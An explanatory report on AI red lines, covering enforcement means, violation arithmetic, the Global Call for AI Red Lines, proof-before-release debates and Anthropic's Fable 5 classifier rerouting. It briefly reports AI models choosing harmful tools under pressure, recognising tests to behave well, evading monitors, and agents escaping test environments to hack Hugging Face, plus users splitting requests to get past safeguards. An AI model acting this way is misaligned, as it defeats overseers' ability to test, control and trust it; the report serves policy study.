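# Whether enforcing AI behavior red lines requires restricting capabilities

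## What a behavior red line is and the ways to enforce one

An AI red line is a ban on something that its supporters think is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some red lines apply to people who use AI, and others to what AI systems do themselves. Western and Chinese scientists agreed on one early list in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under that list, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about any of this. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reproduce the list and call the statement it comes from the most relevant source on red lines. They add that the term has no universally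 accepted definition, and much of the argument over the drawbacks of red lines stems from the lack of one.

### Uses, behaviors and capabilities

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* distinguishes use red lines, which limit what people may do with an AI system, from behavior red lines, which limit what the system itself may do, whether or not a person asked for it. The Forum's example is an AI agent that could finish a legitimate task faster by spying through somebody's webcam. The agent must not do this, even though nobody involved wants anything improper.

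A capability red line goes further. For example, a use red line forbids a person to make a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help, and the person is the one who violates it. A behavior red line forbids the system to give that help to anyone. A capability red line forbids any system that could give the help if it tried. A model that knows enough virology to help but reliably refuses therefore complies with the behavior red line but still violates the capability red line.

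Writers on red lines often conflate capabilities with behaviors. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists applications, capabilities and behaviors side by side, but Schuett and colleagues define red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of any mitigation, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, explains behaviors as "what the AI systems can do". Legislators have a different problem, because a court cannot fine a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts legal bans by whether they target a capability, a use or an outcome, because laws overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies. A behavior red line written into law therefore tends to become a duty on whoever builds or runs the system.

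Even a well-chosen red line can be hard to define. The World Economic Forum's contributors concede this about "advising on weapons of mass destruction", since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge. The same paragraph about growing viruses could help a student revise for an exam or give someone building a weapon a step they were missing.

### Why bans on acts look cheap

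AI is a general-purpose technology. For example, one model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about biology. Many of its abilities are also dual-use, meaning they have both harmless and harmful uses, so limiting an ability to prevent harm also gives up many benefits. Developers have a large financial stake in these abilities too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 they had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers. People who favor limits accept that benefits would be lost. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) grants this about broad restrictions, and says it is why most such proposals include plans for ending them.

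Banning particular acts seems to avoid slowing innovation. The Global Call's organizers say that red lines would prevent severe risks while "allowing safe innovation to continue", and CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* makes the same argument in its title. The argument depends on the engineering assumption that it is possible to prevent an AI system from doing something without removing its ability to do it.

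### Can do and would do

That assumption requires distinguishing capability, which is what a model can do when it tries or when someone makes it try, from propensity, which is how often it does the thing in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two differently. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the transition, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much or too little of a propensity can lower it, so the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only when the propensity is within a certain range.

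Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the 1 percent chance and a timid one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate the expected values. A red line is simpler because only the upper limit of the band matters.

The researchers raised and lowered the propensities of six model families and found that propensity estimates from one set of tasks predicted behavior on others. Capability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either alone. The traits were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the method more than any claim about dangerous conduct.

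*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tools for tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation. Each task came with a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which would reach the goal. The safe tool kept returning errors, the harmful one carried an explicit warning, and the researchers added pressure such as deadlines or scarce resources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0 percent on their measure of choosing the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the harmful tool was given a harmless-sounding name but kept the same warnings. A model's general capability had little to do with its score. Newer models have since replaced these, and the percentages should not be assumed to apply to them, but a propensity measured without pressure may still be a poor guide to behavior under pressure.

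### The means of enforcement

Enforcement can happen at six points, from before a model exists until after it has done harm. "Restricting capability" can mean removing an ability from a model, withholding it from some users, or not building the model at all, and these have very different downsides.

| Means | When it acts | Does it restrict capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Before the model exists | Yes: nobody builds the model |
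| Removal of an ability | During training | Yes: the model lacks the ability |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Before release | Not by itself |
| Capability gating | At release | Yes: some users go without |
| Safeguards | While the model runs | No, though errors block harmless requests |
| Penalties | After a violation | No |

A training limit is the least targeted of these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Such a cap would keep larger models from helping with pathogens only by preventing everything else they would have done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo beneficial abilities and impose costs on industry.

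Removal is more selective. A developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, or trains the finished model to "unlearn" it. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the difficulties with leaving material out: it is hard to find all of the relevant data, removing it might weaken the model's ordinary chemistry and biology, and a developer who has missed something must repeat a very expensive training run. Unlearning avoids repeating the run, but Bengio and colleagues report that current algorithms can be fragile and can damage other abilities.

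Pre-deployment evaluation measures a model's capabilities, such as how much it could help a novice with a pathogen, but doesn't restrict them. Nothing changes unless the model fails and someone with the power to act retrains it, restricts access to it, adds safeguards or shelves it. That step is often missing. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

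A model that passes a test may still have an ability that the testers missed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having an ability, from performance, displaying it successfully, and a test observes only performance. Different prompts, further training or better tools may bring out the missed ability. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

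Capability gating limits an ability to vetted users, so a vaccine laboratory might get detailed virology help while an anonymous account might not. It works only while the developer controls access, and the developer loses that control once anyone can download the model's trained parameters.

Safeguards leave the ability in place and try to stop its use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Refusal training takes place before release, but it counts as a safeguard because it acts when a request arrives and leaves the model's knowledge intact. The Carnegie Endowment's primer warns that anyone who has the model's parameters may be able to undo this training. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they take extra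 computing power and that users sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

Penalties come after the other means of enforcement. The World Economic Forum's contributors think penalties are the natural tool for enforcing red lines on how people use AI, as with other rules on human conduct. For red lines on AI behavior, they would add design requirements beforehand, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible prevention is. One such requirement might be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A fine does nothing about a pathogen that is already spreading, but the prospect of one gives developers a reason to pay for the other means beforehand.

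### If-then commitments

Developers have mostly combined these means through if-then commitments, which require safeguard Y to be in place if a model has ability X. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the safety policies of the leading AI companies as nested commitments of this form. They are attractive because a model without ability X only has to be tested, so people who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous can agree to the same rule.

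The Carnegie Endowment's primer gives an example of an if-then commitment. It applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person in the example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. If a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its parameters where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer who cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model.

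Under that last clause, the commitment restricts capabilities only when no adequate safeguard exists. Bengio and colleagues tabulate company policies as they stood in 2025, which ranged from requiring safeguards to halting development. OpenAI's policy required safeguards and security controls at its "High" level and, at "Critical", a halt to further development until those controls met a stricter standard. Meta's policy ruled out release at one level and called for an end to development at the next. The policy of Naver, a South Korean company, provided for limiting some risky systems to authorized users.

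Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, using a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2. The experts agreed more strongly with adding safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold (1.23) than with pausing development and deployment when no adequate safeguard is available (0.83).

An if-then commitment depends on detecting when a model has the ability that triggers it. Testers can probably never rule an ability out entirely, so the Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests that the commitment take effect when a model seems close to the threshold. Several developers did roughly this in 2025, applying stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a line or would soon be found to have crossed one.

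### A simple model of violations

Some arithmetic helps to show what each means of enforcement can achieve:

expected violations = N × p × c × (1 − s)

N is the number of times a system runs, p is the chance that in any one run the system attempts the forbidden behavior or a user requests it, c is the chance that the system can carry it out, and s is the chance that a safeguard stops it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that N is 1 billion, p is one in a million, c is 0.5 and s is 0.99. A billion occasions then produce 1,000 attempts or requests. The system can carry out 500 of them, the safeguard stops 495, and 5 violations remain. To bring the expected number below 1, p must fall below one in 5 million, c below 0.1, or (1 − s) below 0.002, which means a safeguard that stops more than 99.8 percent.

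For a pathogen, an expected number of violations just below 1 is too high. If violations are rare and independent, an expected number of 1 means about a 63 percent chance of at least one. Reducing that chance to about 1 percent requires an expected number of 0.01, and a safeguard that has to achieve this alone must stop 99.998 percent of what reaches it. For an offense that does little damage each time, 5 in a billion might be a very good record. The formula counts violations but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews fuller risk models that also estimate the magnitude of the harm.

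The means of enforcement affect different factors. Training limits and removal lower c. Gating lowers N, and also lowers p if the vetting keeps out the people most likely to ask. Penalties lower p by deterring people, and training can lower it for things a system might do unprompted, such as copying itself. Safeguards raise s. Evaluation changes none of these factors but provides estimates of all except N. A behavior ban that leaves c high can still succeed if p or (1 − s) is small enough for the number of occasions and the harm involved.

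The formula's weakness is that it multiplies the factors as though they were independent. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, and a real attacker can do better by learning from each refusal. Layers of defense have a similar problem. Two filters that each stop 90 percent of attempts together stop 99 percent if their failures are unrelated, but only 90 percent if whatever fools one also fools the other.

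The factors are even more closely linked when a capable system hides what it does. The skill that raises c may also help the system evade a monitor, which lowers s. If the system recognizes a test, it may behave well during it, leading testers to underestimate both p and c. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams of which probabilities depend on which others, as one way to represent such links. These networks need estimates of every dependency, and for a system that conceals its conduct, those estimates are the hardest to get from testing.

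## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and proof before release

The scientists who drew up the March 2024 list of red lines wanted AI developers to supply convincing estimates of this kind. They met in Beijing on March 10 and 11, hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research group FAR.AI. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about it.

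IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the lines. Developers could do this with rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The leading companies already run evaluations, but nobody has a mathematical proof that a large language model will never deceive anyone. The statement also calls for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

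The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to the United Nations on September 22, 2025. Two nonprofits, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), manage the campaign. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" already in operation. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and there were more than 300 signatories by July 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned of an "uphill battle" to turn words into action. Under the organizers' own, more modest timetable, 2026 would end with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states starting them.

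By early December 2026 there was no agreement on red lines, although AI had become a major subject of diplomacy. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at that autumn's General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were far apart. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the campaign had hoped would produce an agreed list of red lines. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That month the campaign's organizers were still asking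 governments to open negotiations, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which is mainly about self-improving AI.

Governments and companies have found it easier to agree on testing than on limits. On November 9 six countries and ten AI companies signed Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, a timeline that ends well after the campaign's deadline. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief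 calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Even the older talks on autonomous weapons, which the campaign lists among its use red lines, produced no firm rules in November. BNN Bloomberg's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the states agreed only to keep talking for two more years.

### What the lists forbid

Both lists mix limits on what AI systems do with limits on what they can do. Three of the five red lines in the IDAIS statement are about ability. Under them, no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators. Of the other two, one bans power-seeking actions and the other bans the effect of substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

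"Able to" can describe a model's skill or its situation. A model that knows every step needed to copy itself to another server has the skill, but it lacks the opportunity if it runs on a computer with no outside connection and cannot read the files that hold its own parameters. If the red line is about skill, the developer of that model has already violated it and can comply only by removing the ability or not building the model, whereas ordinary computer security might be enough if the line is about the situation. The words "and assistance" support this looser reading, since they suggest an arrangement in which copying needs a step that only a human can take. FAR.AI's account supports the stricter reading, since it describes the scientists as wanting to prohibit the development of systems that can do these things.

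The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives four examples of red lines on AI behavior, but all four restrict releasing, deploying or developing a system rather than directly banning an act.

| Subject | What the example prohibits | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "Uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | Who gets a system that has the ability |
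| Weapons of mass destruction | Deployment of systems that facilitate their development | Release of a system that gives such help |
| Self-replication | Development and deployment of systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without authorization | The ability itself |
| Termination | Development of systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them | The design of the system |

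A developer could comply with the cyberattack line through capability gating, by giving the agent only to vetted security teams. The weapons line would permit a model with extensive knowledge of virology, as long as its safeguards work. If "capable" in the self-replication line means skill, safeguards would not be enough to comply. The termination line doesn't mention skill, but it could still rule out a system skilled enough to resist shutdown. It might also rule out powerful open-weight models, because no one can switch off every downloaded copy.

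The organizers do not endorse these examples as final wording and want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. But their other examples are mixed in the same way. They cite OpenAI's promise to halt development at a critical level of cyber capability as a case of behavior red lines already in operation, though a capability triggers the halt.

### The case for proof in advance

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed to the World Economic Forum's article on red lines. It argues that developers should give high-confidence guarantees of compliance. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* develops this argument further. That article appears on the OECD's AI policy site and invites readers to join the campaign.

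The argument for proof before release begins with harms that nobody can undo, because a check after the violation comes too late to prevent them. Fines and prison sentences deter people when courts can still impose them, and compensation helps when there is someone left to compensate, but these remedies are of little use against a permanent loss of human control over AI.

The article then compares AI with nuclear power. A nuclear operator must show that the probability of a serious failure is extremely low before starting the reactor. Regulators do not relax this requirement when a company doesn't yet know how to meet it. The right level of safety depends on what people need for protection, regardless of what engineers can currently achieve. A behavior red line is a limit on a machine, so it should work like the rules for reactors and aircraft, which require the builder to show that the machine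 is safe.

When nobody understands a model well enough to show that it is safe or dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether it is released. The model goes on sale if regulators must prove danger, but stays in the laboratory if developers must prove safety. At the workshop that The Future Society held in December 2025, several participants raised a related concern about psychological manipulation. Because the harm is often delayed and differs from person to person, they feared that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" would mean that nobody ever acted.

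The World Economic Forum's contributors, who support this approach, say a useful red line should require much more than simple output filters, because part of its purpose is to push companies toward better safety engineering. They call formal proof the gold standard but accept other methods, and they would add built-in safeguards in case the safety argument is wrong.

Proof also requires a definition precise enough to test. The OECD.AI article recommends identifying what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then working through cases to narrow the gray area between them. Self-replication is relatively easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions. For power-seeking, the article suggests banning any action that leaves a system substantially more capable of achieving goals in the future. That ban might also cover an AI agent that installs a useful program to finish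 its work, so the definition still leaves a large gray area.

### If developers cannot prove it

According to the same article, developers of current large language models probably could not prove compliance. One reason is that nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to make precise, high-confidence predictions. The other is that a successful analysis would probably show that the model does cross the line, because language models learn largely by imitating what people have written, and people deceive each other and try to preserve themselves.

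Taken literally, the rule would keep many current language models off the market, even though it names no capability. It would in effect restrict capabilities, since everyone would go without the models' useful abilities too. The article accepts that developers might have to invent new kinds of systems whose safety they can verify.

The rule would also be harder to meet for developers of capable models than for developers of weak ones. The simplest way to show that a system won't do something is to show that it can't. If a model fails at the basic steps of working with pathogens even when skilled testers do all they can to help it, its developer doesn't need to prove anything about its refusals. If the model could do the work, the developer has to prove that its safeguards hold against everyone who might attack them, which is much harder. For weapons and cyberattacks, a proof requirement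 that mentions only behavior would therefore work much like a limit on capability.

Even weak models would fail a proof requirement for some other red lines. The World Economic Forum's list of possible red lines includes defaming real people, impersonating a human, disclosing private information and discriminating. Almost any chatbot can produce a false and damaging sentence about somebody, so a literal proof requirement for defamation would take nearly all of them off the market. The Forum's contributors do not advocate turning every item on their list into law. The argument from irreversible harm wouldn't justify requiring proof for defamation, because courts can order corrections and compensation. That argument justifies requiring proof before release only where the first violation could be catastrophic.

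Regulators could accept a weaker standard of proof. The OECD.AI article mentions that providers of generative AI in China must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Chinese companies have released many language models under this rule, so the regulators evidently accept something less than a guarantee. How burdensome it would be to require proof before release depends on how strong the evidence must be.

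### What a clean test record proves

The most practical kind of evidence is a large number of tests without a violation. Suppose that a system violates a red line with an unknown probability q in each trial. The chance that n independent trials produce no violations is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

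If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 percent. The table shows the upper bound for different numbers of clean trials, and how many violations that rate would produce in a billion uses.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations in 1 billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
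| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A single violation during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10 million takes 47 million trials instead of 30 million. If the developer repairs the fault, the count for the repaired model starts again from zero. The testers also need new prompts, because the developer may have fixed the model's response to the old ones without fixing the underlying problem.

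Other industries do not rely on this method for very rare failures. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer flies 3 billion hours of tests. Instead, engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate from the design how often a dangerous combination will occur. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, and nothing can disable both at once, they fail together about once in a million. Nuclear engineers reason in a similar way. These calculations depend on knowing the parts and how they interact, and developers of language models have no comparable knowledge.

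Testers need fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous requests. In the invented example from the previous section, a billion uses included 1,000 forbidden attempts or requests. If testers send only forbidden requests, 3,000 clean trials are enough to bring the expected number of violations down to 1, and 300,000 are enough for 0.01. A large company could easily run that many. But the calculation assumes that the testers know roughly how many forbidden requests there will be, and that their own requests are a fair sample of them.

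The OECD.AI article stresses that jailbreaks are rarely random errors, because people search hard for them, sometimes with the help of AI. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards. Thirty million random tests would have about a 0.003 percent chance of finding it, but an attacker who did find it could use it every time and post it online for others. The article therefore says statistical error bounds are not sufficient evidence and calls for safe behavior in response to essentially all human inputs.

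The trials may also be less independent than they look. Thirty million prompts that reword the same 1,000 questions provide much less information than 30 million unrelated ones. The evidence is weaker still when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

### What the testing would cost

Developers rarely publish what they spend on evaluations, so the prices here are assumptions. At 1 cent per trial, 30 million short questions and answers would cost $300,000, which is little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. At $1 per trial, 30 million longer tasks for an AI agent would cost $30 million. If each task took 10 minutes and 10,000 ran at once, testing would take about three weeks.

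Someone would also have to check the results. A person reading one transcript a minute would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, so another AI system would have to do most of the grading. Its mistakes would weaken the evidence. If it missed half of all violations, the upper bound would double.

Judging by these sums, a large developer could probably afford a demanding statistical test, though a small one might not. A much larger drawback of a strict rule is that the public would lose any benefits of models that cannot pass. Fears about a new model can also be mistaken. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for most of 2019 because of worries about misuse that now look exaggerated.

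### Objections and replies

Testing before release cannot cover every way a general-purpose model will be used, because users connect models to new software and give them tasks that testers did not anticipate. For this reason, participants at The Future Society's workshop called evaluations before deployment "insufficient" on their own. They wanted the law to require continuous monitoring, incident reporting and periodic external checks.

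Supporters of proof in advance can reply that a safety case was never meant to cover everything. The World Economic Forum's contributors use a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence that concerns safety "for a given application in a given environment". A developer might prove that a customer-service assistant with no internet access cannot copy itself, and then release it only for customer service. This makes proof more feasible, but the developer must give up general-purpose release, which provides much of these models' value.

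A developer could instead rely mainly on continuous safety management, which means releasing a model in stages, monitoring the results, fixing faults and withdrawing the model if necessary. This is probably better for small, reversible harms, because real use exposes problems that testers miss. It is a poor way to enforce a red line on pathogens, where the first failure might kill a great many people. It also doesn't work well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair or withdraw copies that other people hold. The Forum's contributors would use monitoring and automatic shutdown to supplement proof.

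Even a check before release may come too late. The Center on International Cooperation describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this. Such a rule also can't enforce a red line against developing a system, because the developer has already built the model by the time anyone can test the finished version. Enforcing that kind of line requires checking the model during training or predicting beforehand whether it will cross the line. Registering large training runs, as the Beijing scientists proposed, would at least help regulators find the runs they need to check.

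AI models also differ from medicines, although participants at the workshop wanted similarly strict standards for AI products aimed at children. A drug is a fixed substance for a particular condition, and the patients in a trial resemble those who will take it later. A language model has no single purpose, its developer keeps updating it, and some of its users try to make it fail. Drug regulators accept much weaker evidence than a red line would require. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a given side effect shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Regulators may approve the drug anyway, because they weigh its benefits against its risks and keep watching for problems. A red line doesn't allow such weighing. The comparison is still useful on one point, which is that the company selling the product has to provide the evidence.

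Regulators could instead ask for proof of what the developer has done, which is simpler to show. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, dealt with the failures and kept the model's parameters secure. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Developers of current language models could pass such an audit, so it would not keep their products off the market, but even a careful company can release a model that crosses a red line.

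## Weapons assistance and the release of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that did far better than the company's earlier models on many tests. Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available because of this jump in capabilities. The model's skill at hacking caused the most concern. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organizations that defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing.

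This was the bluntest form of capability gating because it kept people outside the program from using the model at all, not just its dangerous abilities. Anthropic said it hoped to offer abilities of this level to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for everyone, and safety classifiers check its conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and runs without some of those safeguards. Both have the same parameters, so Fable 5 has learned everything Mythos 5 has. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the public release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

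The release of Claude Fable 5 is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can ban a behavior, in this case helping people build weapons, while keeping the capability.

### What the model could add to a weapons program

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

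Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1. Specialists who tested it found it could save even experts a lot of time, and two biologists rated it equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. In another trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The model also made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

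The strongest evidence on CB-2 came from a harmless task. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense for rice against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs did better than every specialist pair. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to show that expertise no longer mattered. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. But the result would be surprising if specialists still had a large advantage.

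Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It still added new biology classifiers, which went beyond its rule, since a strict if-then commitment would not have required them until the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, although the consulting firm Deloitte supplied one panel of specialists and reached similar conclusions.

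### How the system reroutes a request

Anthropic had used classifiers for some time to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5's new classifiers cover much more, and they usually hand a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains the process for users of the company's apps:

1. The classifiers check each request, along with everything else the model reads, such as files, web search results and its stored memory of the user. An attached document can therefore set off a block even if the user typed nothing sensitive.
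2. If the classifiers find nothing, Fable 5 begins to answer. They can still stop it partway through.
3. If a classifier fires, the system runs the same request on a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus family. At launch this was Opus 4.8. Biology and chemistry requests later went to the newer Opus 5.
4. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

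Opus has its own safeguards, so a plain request for help with a weapon should fail there too. For developers who build their own software on Fable 5, the request is blocked and they are told why, unless they have set up a fallback.

Rerouting a harmless question by mistake does less damage than refusing it. A student who asks Fable 5 how a virus enters a cell loses little if Opus answers instead, but would get nothing from a refusal. The developer can therefore block more requests to Fable 5.

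In addition to using the classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterward. To help find those patterns, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

### The safety margin

A developer has to choose how dangerous a request must look before a classifier blocks it, but harmful and harmless requests can look alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100. Most harmful requests score above 70, but a well-disguised one might score only 45. Most harmless requests score below 30, but a vaccine researcher's question might score 50. Blocking everything above 70 lets the disguised request through, while blocking everything above 40 stops both it and the researcher's question.

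The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the developer deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find it frustrating. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may unlock only requests in the margin, whose answers are of little use to an attacker.

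For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers try to tell apart, as they stood when Fable 5 returned in July after the suspension described below:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aim to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
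| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, staff training | Allow, apart from errors |

Most of the safety margin lies in the third category, but some of it extends into the fourth. The second category is the hardest to handle with a behavior ban because a hired security tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request. The tester's request is legitimate because the client gave permission, which a classifier cannot detect.

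Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine also means growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to take advantage of this overlap by passing off dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

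Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the company preferred to let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

### Why rare misuse produces many false positives

Even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, users send 10 million biology requests, 10 of which are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 percent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones would block about 10 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

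| | Requests | Blocked | Answered by the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | about 100,000 | about 9.9 million |

The classifier blocks about 100,000 harmless requests to stop 10 malicious ones, so only about one blocked request in 10,000 is malicious. Catching 99.9 percent of malicious requests instead of 99 percent would barely change this ratio, because there are so few of them. To block no more harmless requests than malicious ones, the classifier would have to block only one harmless request in a million.

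Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. If each false positive costs a user the equivalent of $1, stopping 10 malicious requests costs $100,000, or $10,000 each. If a malicious request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, stopping it is worth $1 million on average, a hundred times the cost. If the request would only help somebody commit a $500 fraud, the same classifier does more harm than good. A broad safety margin therefore makes sense for pathogens but not for most of the things people would like AI systems never to do.

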